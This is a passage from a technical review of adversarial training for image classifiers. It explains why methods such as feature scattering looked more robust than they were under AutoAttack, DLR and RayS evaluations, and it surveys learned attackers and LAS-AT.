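| Cross-entropy | 97.30% | 75.55% | 75.34% | 96.35% |
| Feature scattering | 96.12% | 53.19% | 32.54% | 96.47% |
| All three losses | 97.68% | 78.84% | 78.52% | 96.67% |

Here feature scattering produced a much less robust model than cross-entropy, the opposite of the original result on images. It was also a weak attack on defended models. The network trained with cross-entropy lost less than 1 point of accuracy under feature scattering, compared with about 22 points under the other two attacks. Pal and colleagues suggest that feature scattering does not directly make one class overtake another, because it moves examples towards some unknown class.

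Attacks that maximized the sum of the cross-entropy, feature-scattering and margin losses gave better training results than attacks that maximized cross-entropy alone, by about 3 points. In tests with fewer losses, feature scattering was the least useful on its own, but adding it to cross-entropy or to the margin loss improved robustness.

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) instead uses optimal transport in the weight update, training the model to reduce a Sinkhorn-based distance between the features of clean and altered images.

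## Why did feature scattering and similar methods look more robust than they were?

Zhang and Wang tested feature scattering with attacks that maximized cross-entropy or an untargeted margin loss, and both missed many adversarial examples on their model. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released CIFAR-10 model in 2020, they measured a robust accuracy of 36.64%, down from the reported 60.6%. The robust accuracy of related methods dropped by about as much or more.

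### The AutoAttack results

The table compares the robust accuracy reported in each original paper with Croce and Hein's measurement at a budget of 8/255. Sensible adversarial learning (Kim and Wang, 2020) stops each training attack once the loss on the image passes a threshold. The table includes two bilateral models because Wang and Zhang released several.

| Training | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
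|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% | 23.01 |
| Bilateral, model 1 | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.25 |
| Bilateral, model 2 | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 |

In the reported figures, all five newer models beat PGD training by at least 10 points, but under AutoAttack they are 7 to 17 points behind it. They keep some real robustness, while several other defences in the same evaluation scored below 1%.

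The models with higher clean accuracy are generally less robust. Weak training attacks would produce this pattern, because they leave the model freer to fit clean images. Levi and Kontorovich saw the same pattern when they weakened the attack in their own method. The attacks used to train these models do look weak. Feature scattering takes one step towards an objective that doesn't directly reward errors, sensible adversarial learning stops early, and Wang and Zhang trained their best-known bilateral model with half the test budget.

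A weak training attack can explain why these models are less robust than PGD-trained ones, but not why they scored so far ahead in the original tests.

### Which attacks found the missing examples?

Croce and Hein also reported each attack's result separately. Of the four in this table, only Square Attack works without gradients:

| Training | Cross-entropy | Square Attack | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted |
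|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.75% | 53.10% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 59.12% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 66.88% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 56.64% | 61.30% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Bilateral, model 1 | 59.09% | 64.22% | 40.33% | 33.61% |
| Bilateral, model 2 | 69.62% | 66.77% | 36.58% | 29.73% |

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", the rescaled margin loss in AutoAttack:

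$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator and the minus sign together give the ordinary margin loss. The DLR loss is positive only if the answer is wrong. For the cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −1/2. After the attack changes the logits to 1, 1.5 and 0, the loss is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

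Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, so the loss stays the same. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies both differences by 1,000, but the factor cancels, so the loss again stays the same. Neither operation changes the classifier's decisions, so neither should change a good test loss. Cross-entropy stays the same when a constant is added to every logit, but it changes when the logits are multiplied.

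The targeted version replaces the highest wrong-class logit with that of a chosen class t:

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

The denominator has to change as well. With the original denominator, if the true class ranked first and the attack targeted the third-ranked class, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would always be −1. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, one at a time, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class.

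On the PGD-trained model, the three gradient attacks give results within 2 points of each other, and Square Attack is clearly weaker. On the feature scattering model, the gradient attacks' results differ by up to 27 points. Square Attack beats the cross-entropy attack there, which is a classic sign of gradient masking, but the targeted DLR attack beats both. The model's gradients therefore still contain enough information to find adversarial examples, and the cross-entropy attack was using them badly.

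In the same evaluation, switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss, which Zhang and Wang had already tried, accounted for less than half of the drop in the feature scattering model's measured accuracy. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps of 2/255 and five restarts left the model with 66.79% accuracy when the attack maximized cross-entropy, 55.30% with the margin loss and 54.73% with the DLR loss. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered the DLR figure to about 49%, and targeting the wrong classes separately lowered it to 37.29%, though this last attack also used almost twice as many steps.

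When Croce and Hein raised the step size of cross-entropy PGD to 16/255, twice the perturbation budget, the attack became much stronger on the feature scattering model and lowered its accuracy from 66.79% to 57.31%. On the PGD-trained model, the same change weakened the attack, and accuracy rose from 44.83% to 46.46%. With steps this large, the attack jumps between distant points instead of steadily climbing the loss, and Croce and Hein call it an "informed random search". It should beat small steps only if the gradient near the image is a poor guide to where the adversarial examples are.

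### Label smoothing and flat outputs

Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training all train on softened labels. At the ideal output for Zhang and Wang's smoothing of 0.5, the nine wrong classes share half the probability equally, and the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac19\sum_{k\ne y}\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\Big)$$

The attack therefore moves towards the average of nine wrong classes. The gradients for these classes can largely cancel, leaving an update that mostly lowers the true class's logit. An attack that raises one particular wrong class could succeed where this one fails.

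Flat outputs also expose cross-entropy attacks to the weakness that Robey and colleagues described. If the true class has a probability of 0.5, the clean image is already at the edge of the range where even an exact cross-entropy attack can miss an adversarial example.

The DLR loss behaves differently. If the model is right and the second- and third-highest logits are equal, its gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla_x z_{\pi_2}-\nabla_x z_{\pi_3}}{z_y-z_{\pi_3}}$$

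The gradient of the true class's logit no longer contributes, so the attack starts by separating one wrong class from the next. This probably explains why DLR beat the ordinary margin loss by about 10 points on adversarial interpolation and 17 on the second bilateral model in the fixed-step tests. On feature scattering the difference was under 1 point, so flat outputs can't be the full explanation there.

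Ma and colleagues tested label smoothing directly by training networks with and without it. The last column shows accuracy under their own, stronger attack:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothing 0.5 | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD, smoothing 0.5 | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing raised the PGD score by 5.8 points for the adversarially trained network and by 10.9 points for the ordinary one, with no gain in real robustness. This effect alone is too small to explain a 30-point gap.

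Combining label smoothing with a one-step training attack seems to be worse. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that PGD reveals the weakness of networks trained on FGSM examples without smoothing, but fails to do so for networks trained with FGSM, a large random start and smoothed labels. Feature scattering also combines a one-step attack with a random start and smoothed labels, but its attack maximizes a different objective, so this is only evidence about a similar method.

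### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues called the broader problem "imbalanced gradients". The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the highest wrong-class logit and one that lowers the true-class logit. The gradients are imbalanced when one part is so large that it sends the attack in the wrong direction.

Suppose an attack can change one number u, which starts at 0, by up to 1 in either direction. The true class's logit is 2 − u, and the only wrong class has the logit 1 − 0.5u − 2u³:

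| | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 3 | 2 | 1.71 |
| Wrong class | 3.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Margin loss | 0.5 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Answer | Wrong | Right | Right |

At the start, increasing u lowers the true logit by 1 per unit but lowers the wrong logit by only 0.5. The margin attack therefore increases u and gets stuck near u = 0.29, where the answer is still right. An attack that only maximizes the wrong logit decreases u, and at u = −1 the wrong logit exceeds the true one. The true logit has also risen by then, from 2 to 3, so an attack that has to lower the true logit would never reach this point.

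Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Against networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial learning or bilateral training, PGD did better when it only raised the highest wrong logit than when it maximized the full margin. Against a PGD-trained network, raising only the wrong logit did worse, as one would expect from an attack that uses one of the margin's two logits. Cross-entropy attacks on the four imbalanced models performed about as well as attacks that only lowered the true logit.

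They also measured the imbalance by taking the pixels where the two parts have opposite signs, adding up the size of the margin gradient over the pixels each part dominated, and dividing the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio is a warning that a score may be inflated, but it doesn't measure by how much. MART had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial learning and was still over 11 points more robust.

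The margin decomposition attack spends its first 20 steps maximizing only one of the margin's two parts, switching parts at each restart. It then maximizes the full margin for 80 steps. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and shrinks. Feature scattering's accuracy was 69.35% under PGD and 42.16% under this attack. Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it to 36.72%. The PGD-trained network's accuracy only fell from 45.32% to 44.49%. An ensemble of attacks that included both versions lowered feature scattering's accuracy to 36.25%, just below the 36.65% under AutoAttack in the same test.

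Label smoothing is one cause of the imbalance, but sensible adversarial learning is also affected. Ma and colleagues suspect that the cause there is its stopping rule, which can halt the attack when the true class's probability reaches a set value such as 0.7. Training on images from attacks that stop at a fixed confidence may also push the model towards uniform scores for the wrong classes. They didn't test this by removing the rule.

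### Confirmation from a hard-label attack

If the earlier tests overestimated robustness because of their choice of loss, an attack without a loss should do better. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) introduced such an attack. It is a hard-label attack, which means it uses only the model's predicted class, not its probabilities or gradients.

RayS looks for the direction in which the smallest change makes the model wrong. It only considers directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, because strong attacks of this kind tend to change every value by the maximum allowed. It starts with every value going up, then reverses the direction for one block of the image at a time. After each reversal, it checks whether the model is wrong at the shortest distance found so far. If so, a binary search finds the new, shorter distance. If not, the reversal can't help and RayS moves on.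 The blocks get smaller as the search continues.

Chen and Gu ran RayS on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 and up to 40,000 queries per image:

| Training | PGD, 100 steps | Margin, 100 steps | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
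| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

RayS was slightly weaker than the gradient attacks against PGD training and TRADES, as expected for an attack with so little information. Against the other three models, it was stronger than every other attack by at least 10 points. With RayS, the average distance from an image to a wrong answer was also shorter for these three models, at about 0.030, compared with 0.038 for PGD training and 0.040 for TRADES.

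A second comparison in the same experiment points to the loss. SignHunter, another gradient-free attack, maximizes cross-entropy and left feature scattering with 67.3% accuracy, close to the 70.4% under cross-entropy PGD. Square Attack, which uses a margin loss, left it with 55.3%, almost the same as the 54.8% under margin PGD. Changing the loss shifted accuracy by over 10 points, far more than removing the gradients did.

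RayS still missed some adversarial examples. Feature scattering's robust accuracy was 44.5% under RayS, well above the 36.64% under AutoAttack, so a hard-label attack is better for detecting false robustness than for measuring how robust a model is.

### Warning signs and false reassurance

Some of the trouble was visible in Zhang and Wang's published tables, where feature scattering's accuracy fell on all three datasets when the attack took more steps or changed its loss. On SVHN, going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered its accuracy by 10.9 points, compared with only 1.9 for the PGD-trained model. If accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets longer or changes its loss, it has not yet reached its worst-case value.

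Zhang and Wang's evidence against gradient masking was weak. They tested their model on adversarial examples computed on two other networks, one undefended and the other a second feature scattering model. If PGD can't find the adversarial examples on one feature scattering model, it probably can't find them on another.

Ma and colleagues then checked the four imbalanced models for all five of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, and none was clearly present. For feature scattering, PGD was stronger than FGSM, an attack with an unlimited budget reduced accuracy to 0%, and accuracy was 89% on adversarial examples transferred from undefended networks. Random sampling found no adversarial examples, even with 100,000 points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed. Running 400-step PGD with 100 restarts lowered accuracy only from 68.64% to 64.10%.

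SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores, left feature scattering with 71.8% accuracy, which seemed to confirm the PGD result. When Ma and colleagues used their two-stage losses in SPSA, accuracy fell to 54.4%. A gradient-free attack such as SPSA is an independent check only if it also optimizes a different objective.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found signs of gradient masking in feature scattering and adversarial interpolation models, even though they had passed the usual checks. It also found that accuracy under FGSM rises and falls with accuracy under AutoAttack for models without masking. By that pattern, feature scattering's 78.4% accuracy under FGSM would suggest a far more robust model than it is.

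### Does optimal transport help at all?

The AutoAttack evaluation covered only the finished feature scattering model, so it can't show which part of the method made the model robust or which part inflated the score. In Zhang and Wang's ablation, almost all of the gain seemed to come from optimal transport, but they tested the variants only with FGSM, PGD and the margin attack, all of which overestimate the full method's robustness.

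There is some reason to doubt the gain from optimal transport, since that variant's score depended most on which attack was used to test it. Between 20-step PGD and the 100-step margin attack, the optimal transport model lost 9.9 points, the self-matched model lost 6.9, and the models with a label-guided attack or uniform matching lost 5.7 each. All the variants used the same smoothing and one-step training, so they don't explain why optimal transport scored highest.

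Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this ablation under AutoAttack or a comparable test. Until someone does, the ablation gives no usable evidence for or against optimal transport. A useful rerun would train each variant with and without label smoothing. If the label-guided version were as robust as the full method, the transport distance would have added only masking.

### The same mistake with softmax temperature

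A 2025 study shows how large the illusion can get, and it involves no adversarial training in its main experiments. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, divided the logits by a constant τ, the temperature, when computing the training loss. They removed the division for testing. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, where C&W is a margin-type attack:

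| Training temperature | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

If accurate, 94.29% would be about 20 points above the best robust accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026. Xuan and colleagues write that the models don't withstand targeted attacks, but they give no figures. They describe the DLR loss as targeted in effect because it automatically picks the strongest wrong class.

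Xuan and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for label smoothing. At high temperatures, an image's features end up about equally far from every wrong class, so an untargeted attack has no obvious class to aim for. They add that the gradients are small, and vanishing gradients probably explain much of the apparent robustness. If a network trained at τ = 100 gives the true class a logit lead of 5 after the division by τ, the lead is 500 without it. The wrong classes' probabilities then round to zero. Restoring the division before the attack would be an easy way to test this, but they report attacks only at a temperature of 1.

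The C&W column isn't a reliable measure of robustness either. The ordinary network has 19.19% accuracy under C&W and 0% under PGD, so this version of C&W failed to find some adversarial examples even on an undefended model. Xuan and colleagues also used a high temperature in the clean part of the adversarial training loss. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 42.63% to 49.16%, but without a targeted attack, we can't tell whether that gain is real.

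### Tests for a new training objective

AutoAttack is the minimum test for a defence, and it has held up well against attempts to improve on it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds a test by repeatedly adding whichever attack finds the most new adversarial examples per extra step. On 45 leading defences, the resulting ensembles did at least as well as existing ones in all but one case, but the improvements were small. The measured robust accuracy of the top CIFAR-10 model of the time fell from 66.58% to 66.53%. The program chose attacks with three different losses (cross-entropy, DLR and a margin loss targeting each wrong class), which is a good reason not to rely on whichever loss the training attack used.

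The attacks also need enough steps. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a careful evaluation with targeted and untargeted PGD, from one and from several random starts. Accuracy levelled off between 500 and 1,000 steps. Gradient-free attacks were not significantly stronger than gradient attacks, and the full AutoAttack gave a result close to that of a single strong gradient attack. On the evidence above, feature scattering would have failed the first two of these checks, at least with cross-entropy as the loss.

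Even a full AutoAttack evaluation can overstate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable classifiers with an added front end and no component that obviously breaks the gradients. They still resisted AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including the one that searches for the smallest successful change. Square Attack could expose the gradient masking in a single model, but not in an ensemble that picks its members at random. The version of AutoAttack for randomized models contains only gradient attacks, so it can miss the masking.

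A new training objective also needs attacks designed against it. If training softens the labels or rescales the logits, the tester should undo the scaling and target each wrong class separately. If training penalizes a distance between clean and attacked outputs, the tester should check whether an attack that ignores that distance does better. RayS is also useful because it takes little extra work to run, and a hard-label attack that beats the gradient attacks is hard to explain without gradient masking.

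A new objective should be compared with PGD training that uses the same network, label smoothing, schedule and data, so that only the attack differs. Weak training attacks raise clean accuracy, so the comparison should also include PGD training at smaller budgets, until its clean accuracy matches that of the new method. Feature scattering had 3 points more clean accuracy but 7 points less robustness, and PGD training with a slightly smaller budget might have given a better trade-off.

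## Can a network learn to craft the training attacks?

PGD searches from scratch for each image. Several groups have instead trained a second network, a learned attacker, to produce a harmful perturbation in one or two passes. This can make training faster, but the classifier may learn to resist only that attacker and still fail against PGD. Among the methods here with AutoAttack results, the most robust models come from methods in which the network learns only PGD's settings and PGD still computes the perturbation.

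### Two networks in competition

A learned attacker g has its own weights φ, and training searches over those weights instead of over the pixels of each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(\theta,\;x_i+g_\phi(x_i),\;y_i\big)$$

The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into artificial images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In both, two networks with opposed goals train in alternation. Here, however, the generator outputs a small change to a real image, and the other network has to name the image's class. After training, the defender keeps the classifier and discards the generator, which is the part GAN users usually want.

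Both set-ups can be unstable. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which one player chooses x to minimize xy while the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is (0, 0), but players who start at (1, 0) and take tiny gradient steps circle it without getting closer.

A learned attacker also has a built-in limit. One set of weights has to serve every image, so at best it matches a separate search for each:

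$$\max_\phi\frac1n\sum_i L\big(\theta,x_i+g_\phi(x_i),y_i\big)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

Training lowers the left side. It can do this by making the classifier robust, which also lowers the right side, or by moving the classifier's weak points to places the attacker doesn't reach. Tramèr and colleagues described the same two outcomes for one-step training.

### What the attacker receives

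The simplest attacker has to predict the current classifier's weaknesses from the image alone, even though the classifier changes with every update.

The attack network in *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) takes an image and its true label as input and has three fully connected layers of 300 units each. Hamm and Mehra included the label because it makes the attack network easier to train, but this could also let the classifier infer the label from the perturbation.

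Another option is to give the generator the gradient of the classifier's loss, which shows how the current classifier responds to each pixel. An early example is *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017), in which the generator uses each image's gradient to produce a perturbation and the classifier learns from both the original and the altered images.

Jiang and colleagues compared an attacker that receives only the image with one that receives the image and its gradient. For the second attacker, each round of training goes as follows:

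1. Draw a batch of images, run the classifier on them, and compute the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels.
2. Feed each image and its gradient into the attacker, a small convolutional network. Its last layer gives values between −1 and 1, and multiplying them by ε keeps the perturbation within the budget.
3. Add the perturbations to the images and compute the classifier's cross-entropy on the result.
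4. Update the attacker's weights to increase this loss.
5. Update the classifier's weights to reduce it.

A third, recurrent version runs the attacker twice with the same weights. The second pass receives the altered image and a fresh gradient, which imitates two steps of PGD. Jiang and colleagues trained a 34-layer network against each attacker on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

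| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Margin, 100 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – | 294 |
| Image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.5% | 618 |
| Recurrent, two steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% | 805 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – | 1,311 |

Without the gradient, the trained classifier was no more robust than an ordinary one. With it, training took 47% as long as PGD training, or 61% for the recurrent version. A learned attacker still adds substantial time to ordinary training, which took 107 seconds per epoch.

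The gain in robustness over PGD is doubtful, because Jiang and colleagues took the PGD accuracies in this table from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper. On CIFAR-100 they also trained their own PGD baseline, which scored 23.75% under 20-step PGD, while the network trained with the recurrent attacker scored 31.03%. But in *LAS-AT* (2022), Jia, Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of network using PGD with early stopping, and it reached 55.08% on CIFAR-10 and 31.69% on CIFAR-100 under 20-step PGD, both slightly higher than with the recurrent attacker. Jiang and colleagues reported the worst of five runs, so a difference this small means little. The learned attacker therefore seems to match well-tuned PGD training with less computation, at least when the networks are tested with PGD, since Jiang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

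An attacker that receives only the image doesn't always fail this badly. Wang and Yu trained one in 2019 and also penalized large gradients in the classifier. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) reports that Wang and Yu's model scored 91.08% on clean images and 44.28% under ten-step PGD, compared with 47.33% under the same attack for PGD training. The penalty changes the outer loss, so it may account for much of this robustness.

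### Does the classifier overfit its attacker?

Hamm and Mehra showed that a handwritten-digit classifier trained on a fixed set of attacks can remain vulnerable to new ones. They generated one set of FGSM examples, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range, and retrained a classifier on them. Its error on those examples was 1.1%, but a fresh FGSM attack on the retrained classifier raised the error to 81.6%.

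Keeping the attacker in training helps, because it can follow the classifier. Hamm and Mehra also made the classifier anticipate the attacker's next update, by minimizing

$$f(\theta,\phi)+\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\phi f(\theta,\phi)\big\|^2$$

where f is the average loss on attacked images and σ is the attacker's step size. If the gradient with respect to φ is small, the attacker gains little from its next step. With a budget of a fifth of the pixel range, a newly trained attack network caused 36.4% errors on a classifier trained this way and 89.7% on one trained by plain alternation. On CIFAR-10, the two methods performed about equally.

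They then tested whether robustness carried over between types of attack. At a budget of a tenth of the range, a digit classifier trained against gradient attacks had an error rate below 10% under FGSM but 95.6% under a learned attacker. A classifier trained against the learned attacker had an error rate of 1.0% under that kind of attack and 10.9% under FGSM, which it had never trained on. This suggests that the learned attacker covered much of what FGSM could find. But FGSM is a weak test, and on CIFAR-10 gradient attacks were very effective against classifiers trained against the learned attacker.

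The evidence from Jiang and colleagues is also mixed. If a classifier had overfitted to its attacker, it should do much better against that attacker than against PGD. The classifier trained against an attacker that received the image and gradient scored 49.68% against that attacker and 47.72% against 100-step PGD, while the recurrent version scored 52.71% and 52.12%. A learned attacker that uses gradients can therefore be almost as strong as a long PGD attack.

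A slim attacker, which shrinks the image internally to save time, gave a less reliable result. The classifier trained against it with gradients scored 53.02% under 20-step PGD but only 42.72% under a margin-type attack, whereas with the full-size attacker the margin attack was weaker than PGD. The slim attacker was also less stable in training, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that shrinking the image loses information.

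### The version built on adversarial interpolation

Jiang and colleagues also combined their attacker with adversarial interpolation, the method that shifts an image's features relative to those of a random partner and softens its label. The learned attacker receives the image and the gradient of the feature similarity:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
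| One gradient step | 90.43% | 67.84% | 61.69% |
| Learned attacker | 91.65% | 79.20% | 73.46% |

These figures are probably far too high. The 73.46% nearly matches the RobustBench record of April 2026, although this model trained only on ordinary CIFAR-10 data. AutoAttack nearly halved the reported accuracy of the original adversarial interpolation model, and the learned version uses the same softened labels and the same kind of feature objective. Its accuracy also drops by almost 6 points when the attack switches from cross-entropy to a margin loss.

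Jiang and colleagues checked for gradient masking with random perturbations, examples from other models and very large budgets. But they ran these checks on the classifiers trained with cross-entropy attackers, and the original interpolation model had passed similar ones. Attacking each wrong class in turn would be a much better test. No one seems to have reported that test for the learned version, so the masking is likely but unconfirmed.

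### Adding noise for variety

A deterministic network produces one perturbation per image at each stage of training. Adding random noise as an input lets the network produce many. In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gave their generator the image, its gradient and noise. They ran the generator repeatedly to strengthen the perturbation and added a loss term that rewards different outputs for different noise.

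The released CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 34.95% under AutoAttack, compared with a reported 37.40%. The small drop suggests that the original test was sound. The model is less robust than Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model, which scores 44.04%, and its clean accuracy of 78.91% is also lower. These comparisons don't control for network size. On handwritten digits, the two methods are almost equal under AutoAttack, at 87.99% and 88.50%.

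Baytaş and Deb went further and gave their generator neither the image nor the gradient. It turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation, which is added to a training image. The generator maximizes the optimal transport distance between the features of the clean and altered batches, as in feature scattering. The classifier minimizes cross-entropy on the altered images plus the same distance.

A generator that can't tell images apart can only look for patterns that raise the average loss. Suppose adding a pattern to one image gives a loss of 3 and subtracting it gives 0.1, while for a second image the losses are reversed. Attacking each image separately gives an average loss of 3, but the generator averages 1.55 whichever sign it chooses.

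The results fit this limit. Both models in the table are wide 28-layer networks, tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.25% | 49.67% | 45.91% | 45.29% | 46.54% |
| Generator from noise | 94.17% | 69.02% | 57.50% | 48.62% | 27.54% |

Baytaş and Deb's claim that the robustness is comparable to that of the best methods holds only for the weaker tests. The generator-trained model's accuracy drops 20 points when the attack goes from 7 to 100 PGD steps, and another 21 when the attack's loss changes. Accuracy was still falling, so 27.54% is an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, and they did not run AutoAttack.

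Training against a generator didn't give better protection against other generators. Under AdvGAN, an attack that trains a new network to fool the finished classifier, the generator-trained model scored 72.44% and the PGD-trained model scored 84.98%.

Their ablation also suggests that the generator's objective mattered less than the classifier's outer loss. Training the classifier without the transport distance reduced accuracy under 20-step PGD from 57.50% to 24.55%, while switching only the generator from that distance to cross-entropy reduced it to 52.01%. Since PGD overestimates this model's robustness, these differences may partly reflect gradient masking.

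*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021) trains a noise generator to improve robustness to several types of perturbation at once, such as those whose budgets are measured in different ways. Hamm and Mehra had earlier proposed training on whichever of several attackers is strongest at the time, but left this for future work because of the computation required.

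### Learning the settings of PGD

LAS-AT, short for "learnable attack strategy", avoids the weakness of a narrow attacker by keeping PGD. For each image, a strategy network chooses a perturbation budget from 3 to 15 (in units of 1/255), a step size from 1 to 6 and a number of steps from 3 to 15. PGD then runs with those settings.

The strategy network can't learn in the usual way, because no gradient passes through a choice such as "seven steps". Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning. The network gives a probability to each setting, draws one at random, and receives a score R for the attack that follows. The update uses

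$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb E[R]=\mathbb E\big[R\;\nabla_\phi\ln p_\phi(a\mid x)\big]$$

where a is the chosen combination of settings. Only the probability needs a gradient, so PGD can remain a black box.

Suppose a network chooses between two strategies, each with probability 0.5, and raising a single number s makes the first more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to s is 0.5 for the first strategy and −0.5 for the second. If their scores are 2 and 1, the average update is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. This raises s, so the network chooses the better strategy more often, without a formula for how the settings affect the score.

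The score has three parts:

$$R=L_{\text{attack}}-2\,L_{\text{robust}}-4\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first part is the classifier's cross-entropy on the attacked image. For the other two, Jia and colleagues take a trial update of the classifier on that image, then measure the updated classifier's loss on standard PGD examples and on clean images. The strategy network is thus rewarded for attacks that improve the classifier when it trains on them, as well as for attacks that raise its loss. With a smaller network, using only the first part gave 49.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, and using all three gave 49.89%.

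Jia and colleagues added learned strategies to three existing methods on a 34-layer network. One of them, adversarial weight perturbation, also perturbs the classifier's weights during training:

| Method | Clean, fixed settings | Clean, learned | AutoAttack, fixed settings | AutoAttack, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.17% | 86.23% | 51.69% | 53.58% |
| TRADES | 85.72% | 85.24% | 53.40% | 54.15% |
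| Weight perturbation | 85.57% | 87.74% | 53.90% | 55.52% |

The gains are modest, but they hold under AutoAttack and mostly come without a loss of clean accuracy. On a much larger network, the weight-perturbation version reached 57.61%, compared with 57.20% that Gowal and colleagues achieved without extra data.

Part of the gain may come simply from larger budgets, which also helped in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. The strategy network starts with a wide spread of budgets but ends up choosing mostly large ones, while the fixed methods train at 8/255. Jia and colleagues report that their method also beat random search and two automatic search methods over the same range of settings, which is some evidence that the learning itself helps.

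Unlike the other learned attackers, this one makes training slower than PGD does. On an 18-layer network, training took 261 minutes with PGD and 365 minutes with the learned attacker. Updating both networks equally often would have taken 1,378 minutes.

### Sampling attacks from a distribution

A training attack can also draw perturbations from a probability distribution around each image. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 as Adversarial Distributional Training, where the inner maximization searches for a harmful distribution instead of a single harmful point. The average loss is highest when the distribution puts all its weight on the worst perturbation, so such a method must reward spread or it becomes an ordinary attack. Baytaş and Deb judge Adversarial Distributional Training to be less robust than the best methods of the time but more consistent across attacks.

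Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, fix the form of the distribution in advance:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x')\;\propto\;e^{\,c_2L(\theta,x',y)}\;e^{-c_1\|x'-x\|^2}$$

An altered image x′ is likely if it has a high loss and lies close to the original, with c₁ and c₂ setting the balance between the two. The attack samples from this distribution using Langevin dynamics, which alternates random noise with gradient steps. Training then gives less weight to the images with the highest loss, because the aim is probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random perturbation leaves the network's answer correct.

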